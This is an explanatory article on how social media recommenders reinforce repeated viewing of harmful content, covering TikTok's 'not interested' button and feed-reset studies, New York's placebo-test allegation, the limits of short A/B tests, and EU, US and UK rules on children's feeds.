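Researchers were slow to measure whether the buttons work for the person who presses them. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) identifies Ricks and McCrosky's 2022 study for Mozilla as the first quantitative study of YouTube's buttons. They gave volunteers a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to every suggested video. An earlier study by Smith, Bullen and Huerta had noted that people can use such buttons only after an unwanted video has appeared.

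*When 'For You' Isn't For You* tested TikTok's mobile app with accounts that first showed an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. After the accounts had searched for a topic and watched 25 videos about it, 38% to 45% of their next 200 videos were on that topic. The researchers then copied the accounts and made the copies behave differently for another 200 videos. In a preliminary experiment on cooking, the results were:

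| Behaviour towards cooking videos | Cooking share of the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Pressed "not interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure did not differ significantly from that of accounts with no personalisation. The button had this effect even though these accounts watched each cooking video before pressing it, so the explicit signal outweighed the implicit one. In the main experiment, the button reduced unwanted videos more than skipping did in 10 of 15 runs, and made no significant difference in the other five. But TikTok puts the button in the share menu or behind a long press, so many people may never find it.

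When accounts that had skipped a topic began to watch it again, the topic returned in 11 of 15 runs. The researchers call this a relapse, meaning that the account got significantly more videos on the topic than a copy that kept rejecting them. Relapses were less common after accounts had used the button, and less common for sports betting than for cooking or fitness.

A good recommender should do some of this, because people regain old interests. But someone who is trying to stop gambling may watch one betting video in a weak moment, and a system that treats this as a change of mind will make the next weak moment more likely. A control that recorded a lasting decision, such as "no betting videos until I say otherwise", would suit that person better than one that new viewing data can outweigh.

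A feed reset clears the system's estimate of the user but does not change the user's behaviour. In the invented example, a reset would return sad videos to 10% of the feed. If the person still watched them 1.5 times as long as other videos, sad videos would again make up more than half of the feed after six updates. Time limits reduced phone use in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, and less viewing gives the loop fewer chances to repeat. But time limits do not change how the system selects videos, so every video watched within the limit can still be sad.

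### New York's allegation against TikTok

A reset helps only if it works, and New York's attorney general, Letitia James, alleges that TikTok gave some users one that did nothing. The allegation appears in parts of a lawsuit that became public on 7 October 2026, as Jones (2026) reports for Reuters in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*.

TikTok's Algo Refresh feature was supposed to reset recommendations for people who wanted to escape unwanted or potentially harmful videos. According to the lawsuit, TikTok repeatedly ran "ghost" or placebo experiments in 2023 on thousands of people who tried to use such features, including teenagers and children. These users believed they had activated the feature, but their feeds did not change. The lawsuit alleges that TikTok compared them with users of the working version to study the effect on time spent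 in the app and on advertising revenue.

It quotes an internal chat in which a product manager for digital well-being objected that the feature was about transparency and control and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that." It also alleges that TikTok misled users about the working version, which had only a temporary effect.

TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations in court filings. In a statement that Jones quotes, the company said it keeps improving its app and, like other companies, tests how changes perform in practice. The lawsuit also covers the earlier experiment that included Nasca's account. TikTok has confirmed that some users keep the original version of the app during tests but denies that this makes the platform less safe for them, according to Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026).

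If the allegation is true, TikTok left feeds unchanged for some people who had asked for help changing them. A placebo group has a scientific use, because people who ask for a reset may already be changing how they use the app. Their viewing could fall even if the button did nothing, so comparing them with people who never pressed it could exaggerate its effect. But TikTok could have avoided this problem without deceiving anyone, for example by offering the feature to a random half of users first and comparing everyone in that half with everyone in the other.

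### Why short tests misjudge remedies

Platforms usually evaluate a change with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to either the new version or the existing one. Cunningham and colleagues report that the tests companies use to decide whether to launch a change typically last one to two weeks. That is often too short to show the benefit of a remedy that slows a feedback loop, because the benefit builds up over time while the drawbacks appear immediately.

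Suppose each update multiplies the ratio of sad videos to others by 1.5, and a remedy reduces that factor to 1.1. After one update, sad videos would be 10.9% of the feed with the remedy and 14.3% without it, a difference of about three percentage points. After ten updates, they would be 22% and 86.5%, a difference of 64 points. A company that stopped the test after one update might decide the benefit was too small to justify the lost viewing time. YouTube would have reached the wrong conclusion about its tabloid videos if it had looked only at the three-week result.

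Short tests can also make a remedy look more effective than it is. A test that ended while people were still pressing "not interested" would miss the relapses that followed on TikTok, and a drop in anger measured within the feed may be gone by the final survey.

Testing a remedy is also harder when all users share one model. If 1% of users get a new ranking and the platform retrains the model on everyone's logs, 99% of the training data still come from the old ranking. The test therefore measures the remedy's effect with a model trained mostly on unprotected feeds. After a full launch, the model would learn from the new feeds too, and the effect could grow or shrink. If half of all users got the new ranking in a test, training on their data would also change the control group's feeds, and the measured difference could be too small. Creators also have little reason to change what they make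 during a small test, but they might after a full launch.

A longer test captures more of the learning, although it does not fix the problem of a shared model. Moehring and colleagues recommend that platforms continuously run holdout experiments of at least 12 months, publish the combined results and let independent auditors check them. The holdout group may be better off if the platform is withholding a new way of increasing engagement, but withholding a safeguard for a year is much harder to justify. After Nasca's death, TikTok's review recommended a maximum of seven days, which is too short to observe a slow feedback loop. A company could instead compare a strong and a weak version of the safeguard for a year, so that everyone in the test has some protection.

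## What do regulators and courts now require?

Platforms have mostly chosen their own remedies, but regulators and courts have begun to make some of those choices for them. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the European Union's rules for very large platforms, issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's For You feed breaks EU law. TikTok denies this, and the Commission has not yet made a final decision.

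### The case against the For You feed

According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one kind of content, the more of it the feed recommends, and this can damage mental health when the content is about sadness, isolation or body image. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the longer press release, IP/26/2361, which describes how TikTok's system treats repeated viewing of weight-loss videos as a positive sign of interest.

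The Commission's investigators deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, as Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*. The Commission isn't asking TikTok to delete anything. Officials gave the examples of "what I eat in a day" videos and the SkinnyTok trend, which can look harmless individually but do damage when a feed contains hundreds. Firullo made the same point about smoothie recipes. A Commission spokesperson listed harms including stress, anxiety, low self-esteem and the worsening of existing eating disorders, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich*.

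The Commission has TikTok's internal documents and data as evidence. Psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design also helped it review about 20,000 videos, Martin reports. Participants in the study by Griffiths, Harris and colleagues each received about 375 videos a day, a rate at which one person would see 20,000 in about 53 days. Officials told reporters that they had enough information without the exact algorithm. They are keeping their testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, so outside researchers can't yet check the results.

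TikTok already has tools meant to break up repetitive feeds, but the Commission considers them ineffective because dispersion does not reduce repetition enough, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and "not interested" stops working after a while. The Commission, quoted in Bot Mutiny, attributes the last problem to the algorithm prioritizing viewing time over the user's choice to see less of something. The audit with cloned TikTok accounts similarly found that topics often came back once an account started watching them again.

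In its 2025 risk assessment, TikTok acknowledged that repeated exposure to "Concentrated Content" may harm well-being even if every video follows the rules. Isola (2026) examines this assessment in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* TikTok grouped the risk with others, such as extended use and dangerous challenges, and rated the whole group medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. To support the lower rating, it cited removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion, which is meant to break up runs of similar videos, applies to videos that TikTok does not remove. As Isola points out, removal figures therefore don't measure whether a user still gets a fifth video in a row on the same theme.

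### What would change if TikTok stopped using viewing time?

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' stated preferences, stop using viewing time as an indicator, make its controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly. Martin reports that officials believe this is the first enforcement action of its kind in the world.

Without data on viewing time, TikTok would have had almost no way to identify which accounts in the audit by Jamie and colleagues were lingering on mental-health videos.

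It would not end the use of engagement, however. In the invented example of a post on X, removing dwell time would cut the score from 0.140 to 0.060, and the predicted replies, likes and copied links would have more influence on the post's position. A post that provokes angry replies would still do well. Explicit preferences can also reflect a vulnerability. Someone with anorexia may sincerely choose "weight loss" from a list of topics, so a platform that followed that choice would still need to limit repetition.

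### How the case could end

TikTok told the Associated Press that the findings are "fundamentally inaccurate and distort our platform's architecture" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The company can now inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing. The procedure has no fixed deadline.

If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. TikTok doesn't publish its turnover, but *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that its parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025. With sales at that level, a fine based on the whole group could reach about $11 billion. Fines have been far smaller so far, and Ströbele Romero reports that the Commission says it wants a solution rather than a penalty. In December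 2025, the Commission closed an earlier dispute with TikTok over advertising transparency by accepting binding commitments.

### The duties behind the case

The legal basis is the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these services to assess "systemic risks", including foreseeable harm to minors and to people's mental well-being, and to consider how their recommender systems contribute. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. In its November finding, the European Commission accuses TikTok of violating both articles.

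Isola argues that a safeguard's effectiveness should be judged by whether it reduces how often and for how long people get harmful runs of similar videos. A platform could not meet that test by counting how many people had opened a settings menu.

Article 38 also requires at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. TikTok announced in 2023 that Europeans who switched off personalisation would see videos popular in their area and around the world. This gives users an alternative, but they have to find the setting and give up personalisation altogether. Meta's experience with hidden like counts suggests that very few people change a default.

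Article 28 gives children additional protection on all but the smallest platforms that minors can use. It requires "a high level of privacy, safety, and security", and in July 2025 the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines explaining what that means (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*). Under European Commission guidance, a platform can't escape the duty merely by banning children in its terms and conditions.

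The guidelines also deal directly with the loop. 5Rights Foundation's *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that, under the guidelines, recommenders for minors should prioritize explicit signals and use implicit ones only when this is in the child's best interests. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which published *Better Feeds*, considers this the first regulatory framework to distinguish between the two kinds of signal. It adds that, under the guidelines, a child's feedback should have a "lasting impact" on the feed, which would address the relapses seen on TikTok. But the guidelines are not legally binding, as Dreyer notes in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*.

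The November finding was the Commission's third against TikTok in 2026. All three are preliminary, and they concern different parts of the service.

| Date | Subject | What the Commission objects to |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Addictive design | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender |
| 24 July | Minors' accounts | Under-18s can make their accounts public, and the feed can recommend posts by 16- and 17-year-olds to anyone |
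| 6 November | Rabbit holes | The feed repeatedly recommends similar content that may be harmful |

The European Commission's February finding, described in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), also mentions the recommender, but it is mainly about features that keep people scrolling. The latest finding, from November, is about what people see while they scroll. TikTok called the February allegations "categorically false and entirely meritless".

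The July finding concerns children who post on TikTok as well as those who watch. *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator (IDPC), says that even people without a TikTok account may be able to view a minor's public posts. MLex's *TikTok’s minors’ account settings breach digital rules, EU Commission says* (2026) lists the risks as unwanted contact, cyberbullying and predatory behaviour.

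### The proposed KIDS Act

On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would make much of the guidance on children's feeds binding. News coverage concentrated on the act's age limit, which would bar under-15s from opening their own accounts on social networks and video platforms that pose certain risks, although parents could set up restricted accounts for 13- and 14-year-olds. Dreyer points out that the age limit is a small part of a draft with more than 40 articles.

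Article 10 deals with recommenders and would apply to everyone under 18. Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, describes four obligations. A platform would have to:

- give explicit preferences priority and the most weight
- switch off, by default, recommendations driven by implicit signals from a minor's behaviour
- avoid using personal data collected outside the service
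- avoid suggesting content that puts minors at risk, including when the risk comes from seeing it repeatedly

The platform would also have to evaluate its recommender by measures of quality, safety and mental health. The proposal's text is stricter than Martin's description of it as a ban on relying "solely" on engagement signals. A system that based half of its score on viewing time and half on stated interests would not rely solely on engagement, but it would still break the default rule. However, "by default" suggests that someone could switch the implicit signals back on, so the rule's effect will depend heavily on who can do so and how often the app prompts them.

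Officials told Martin that their TikTok investigation had directly inspired the provision. The act would also shift the burden of proof to platforms, which would have to show that their services are safe. Under the DSA, Dittmer complains, regulators must prove non-compliance without clear enough standards, which makes enforcement slow.

The KIDS Act is not yet law. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act* says the Commission is collecting comments on it. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both agree on a text. Parliament may want to go further. The European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs* reports that in November 2025 its members called for a ban on engagement-based recommenders for minors and a minimum age of 16 for social media.

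Adults may get some help from the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law the Commission proposed in November 2026. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this proposal and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Shortly before the Digital Fairness Act proposal was published, Isola expected it to require accessible controls for switching off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Those controls would affect how long people watch but not necessarily what the recommender learns from their viewing.

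### Is a recommendation the platform's own speech?

American regulators have less freedom because two laws protect platforms. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what other people post. The First Amendment limits the government's power to interfere with speech, including a publisher's choices about what to publish.

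Courts disagree about whether Section 230 covers recommendations. The Supreme Court took up the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023 but decided the case without answering it. In *Anderson v. TikTok* in 2024, a ten-year-old girl had died after attempting a choking "challenge" from a video TikTok recommended to her. A federal appeals court ruled that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect it. In 2025, a different appeals court ruled in *M.P. v. Meta* that Section 230 did protect Facebook's algorithm.

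How far the First Amendment protects a feed depends partly on how the feed works. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders posts according to its own standards. But the Court said it was not addressing feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". A feed that learns only from viewing time would fit that description, and might have less protection than one that reflects editorial judgement.

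Few real feeds follow users' behaviour alone. X adjusts its scores for variety, and TikTok spaces out videos on certain themes. Platforms could have an odd incentive to add editorial rules, including safety rules, to systems that otherwise follow behaviour, because those rules might strengthen their constitutional defence.

The two defences are also awkward to combine. A platform that argues its recommendations are its own speech strengthens its First Amendment case, but risks a court concluding, as the *Anderson* court did, that Section 230 does not apply. Platforms reply that the defences are consistent because publishing other people's work always involves selecting it, and Congress meant to protect that selection. The Supreme Court has not decided the question.

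### Trials and settlements in 2026

Lawyers for injured users have tried to avoid Section 230 by suing over the apps' design instead of particular posts. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman who said the apps had addicted her as a child and harmed her mental health. The jury awarded her $6 million in total. TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, had settled with her before trial. The same month, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law in a case about child safety.

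Neither verdict isolates the recommender's role. The Los Angeles case covered recommendations together with autoplay, notifications and endless scrolling, and a jury does not have to estimate how much each contributed. The verdicts make designing for engagement financially riskier, but they don't specify which signals engineers should remove.

Settlements can be more specific about design. In late August 2026, Meta agreed to child-safety rules that a court will enforce. Stonelake (2026) argues in *Meta’s Agreed Child Safety Rules and How Congress Makes Them Law* that the agreement proves the requirements are feasible, but that a law imposing them broadly would not survive constitutional review. Stonelake is a former Meta employee who has sued the company, but the legal point does not depend on her experience there, because a company can agree to limits that a legislature might have no power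 to impose.

TikTok reached its own settlement in Alabama. Commission officials told Martin that, compared with their case, it "does not go as deep" into the recommendation system. The officials have an interest in making their own action look more ambitious, but the difference matters for the feedback loop, because a settlement can restrict notifications or screen time and still let the ranking system learn from all the viewing that remains.

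### State laws on children's feeds

Several American states have passed laws that apply to the personalised feed itself.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main rule on feeds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 976 | Under-18s | Parental consent for personalised feeds, with a one-hour daily default | TikTok lost its first attempt to block it |
| California AB 1709 | Under-16s | No personalised feeds or autoplay | Google, Meta and TikTok are challenging it |
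| New York SAFE for Kids Act | Under-18s | Parental consent for algorithmic feeds and overnight notifications | Takes effect on 25 January 2027 |

California passed the consent law in 2024. A trade association for the platforms challenged it, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, largely ruled against the association in September 2025. The court reasoned that whether an algorithm expresses anything depends on the facts about each platform, so the companies had to bring their own cases, which they did. Meta argued in August 2026 that without quick relief it would have to "fundamentally transform its services", according to MediaPost's *Platforms Petition Court To Block Kids Recommendation Restrictions* (2026). Rijo's *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss* (2026) reports that TikTok lost in November and that the Ninth Circuit may rule again.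 TikTok already gave under-18s a default limit of 60 minutes a day, so the parental consent requirement is the larger change.

California banned personalised feeds for under-16s in September 2026, according to *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s* (Stanciuc, 2026). Platforms that break the law face penalties of up to $50,000 per child. Only the state can enforce it, so parents cannot sue under it (Rijo, 2026, *California fines platforms up to $50,000 per child served addictive feeds*). New York's rules on addictive feeds became final in July 2026, two years after the state passed its law. *New York's SAFE for Kids rules will restrict addictive algorithmic feeds* (Kalau, 2026) gives the date on which platforms must comply.

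These laws restrict personalised feeds on every subject, from football to self-harm. American courts are generally most suspicious of laws that single out speech because of its content, so a state that limited only sad videos would probably find its law harder to defend. This gives American legislators a reason to regulate feeds on all subjects, whereas the EU can ask TikTok to reduce runs of videos about weight loss without restricting guitar lessons.

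### The United Kingdom

The UK's Online Safety Act (2023) bases its rules on the type of content. Since July 2025, services that children are likely to use have had to assess the risks to children and take proportionate steps to reduce them. The regulator, Ofcom, expects platforms with risky recommenders to keep content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds, and to make other harmful content, such as violent material, less prominent. It has also identified content that promotes depression or shames people's bodies as a risk to children. The British rules therefore come closer to addressing the problem of lawful content in the TikTok case, but they still depend on platforms recognising which videos are harmful. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The government has also announced a social media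 ban for under-16s (LaCasse, *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*).

### Free expression and proof of harm

Commission officials stress that they are not asking for any videos to be removed. But a requirement to show less of a lawful subject affects the people who post about it. If TikTok reduces repetition by recommending fewer videos about eating disorders, someone describing their recovery may lose much of their audience. A rule about the signals a recommender uses is less intrusive than a rule about the subjects it shows, because it doesn't require anyone to decide which videos are bad for people.

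Platforms and their supporters object to the broader bans as well. In *Banning Personalized Social Media Content Feeds for Minors Is Unproductive and Misguided*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Calvert (2026) argues that the federal courts should block California's ban for under-16s. Such a ban also removes useful personalisation. For example, a 15-year-old interested in astronomy would lose astronomy recommendations because other teenagers get too many videos about dieting.

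There is still little evidence that recommendations cause lasting harm, but how much this matters depends on the law. A user suing for negligence has to persuade a jury that the design contributed substantially to their illness. Under the DSA, regulators can find that a platform failed to assess and reduce a foreseeable risk without proving that the feed made any particular person ill. Studies that link eating disorders to feeds full of dieting videos may therefore justify a duty to investigate, even though they can't show whether the disorder or the feed came first.

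Weak evidence becomes a bigger problem when regulators choose a remedy, because Article 35 requires measures to be proportionate. Barring TikTok from using viewing time to recommend videos to any adult in the EU would affect people whose feeds do them no harm. To judge whether that is proportionate, regulators need to estimate how much harm it would prevent and how much worse the feeds would become. Viewing records and reviews of 20,000 videos can establish what TikTok showed people, but a large randomised trial of a feed that doesn't use viewing time would be better evidence of what the change would achieve. TikTok is in the best position to run one.

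### Age checks and the design that remains

A law that protects only children requires platforms to know who is a child. Under the KIDS Act, platforms would have six months from the date the rules apply to determine which existing account holders are under 15, and would have to disable any account whose owner's age they could not determine. Rijo reports that they would normally have to use an EU age verification system, unless they were already highly confident that a user was old enough. Many adults might therefore have to prove their age. From January 2027, California's consent law will also require platforms to reasonably determine that a user is not a minor before providing a personalised feed without a parent's consent.

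Members of the European Parliament support age checks that preserve privacy but have warned that the checks must not become surveillance tools, according to Brussels Signal's *EP calls for tightened safety measures for minors online* (2025). An age check can in principle confirm that someone is over 15 without revealing a name or date of birth. Users' trust will depend on who runs the system and what it records. People without suitable documents could still lose access.

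Dittmer objects to the bans on teenage users for a different reason. They restrict children but let companies keep the same design, so everyone above the age limit remains exposed to it. California's ban would not help a 19-year-old with anorexia, and it would stop protecting a 15-year-old at 16. The KIDS Act partly addresses this because its rules on recommenders apply until users turn 18, three years after they can open their own accounts. The changes the Commission wants in the November case against TikTok would go further, because they would apply to adults too.
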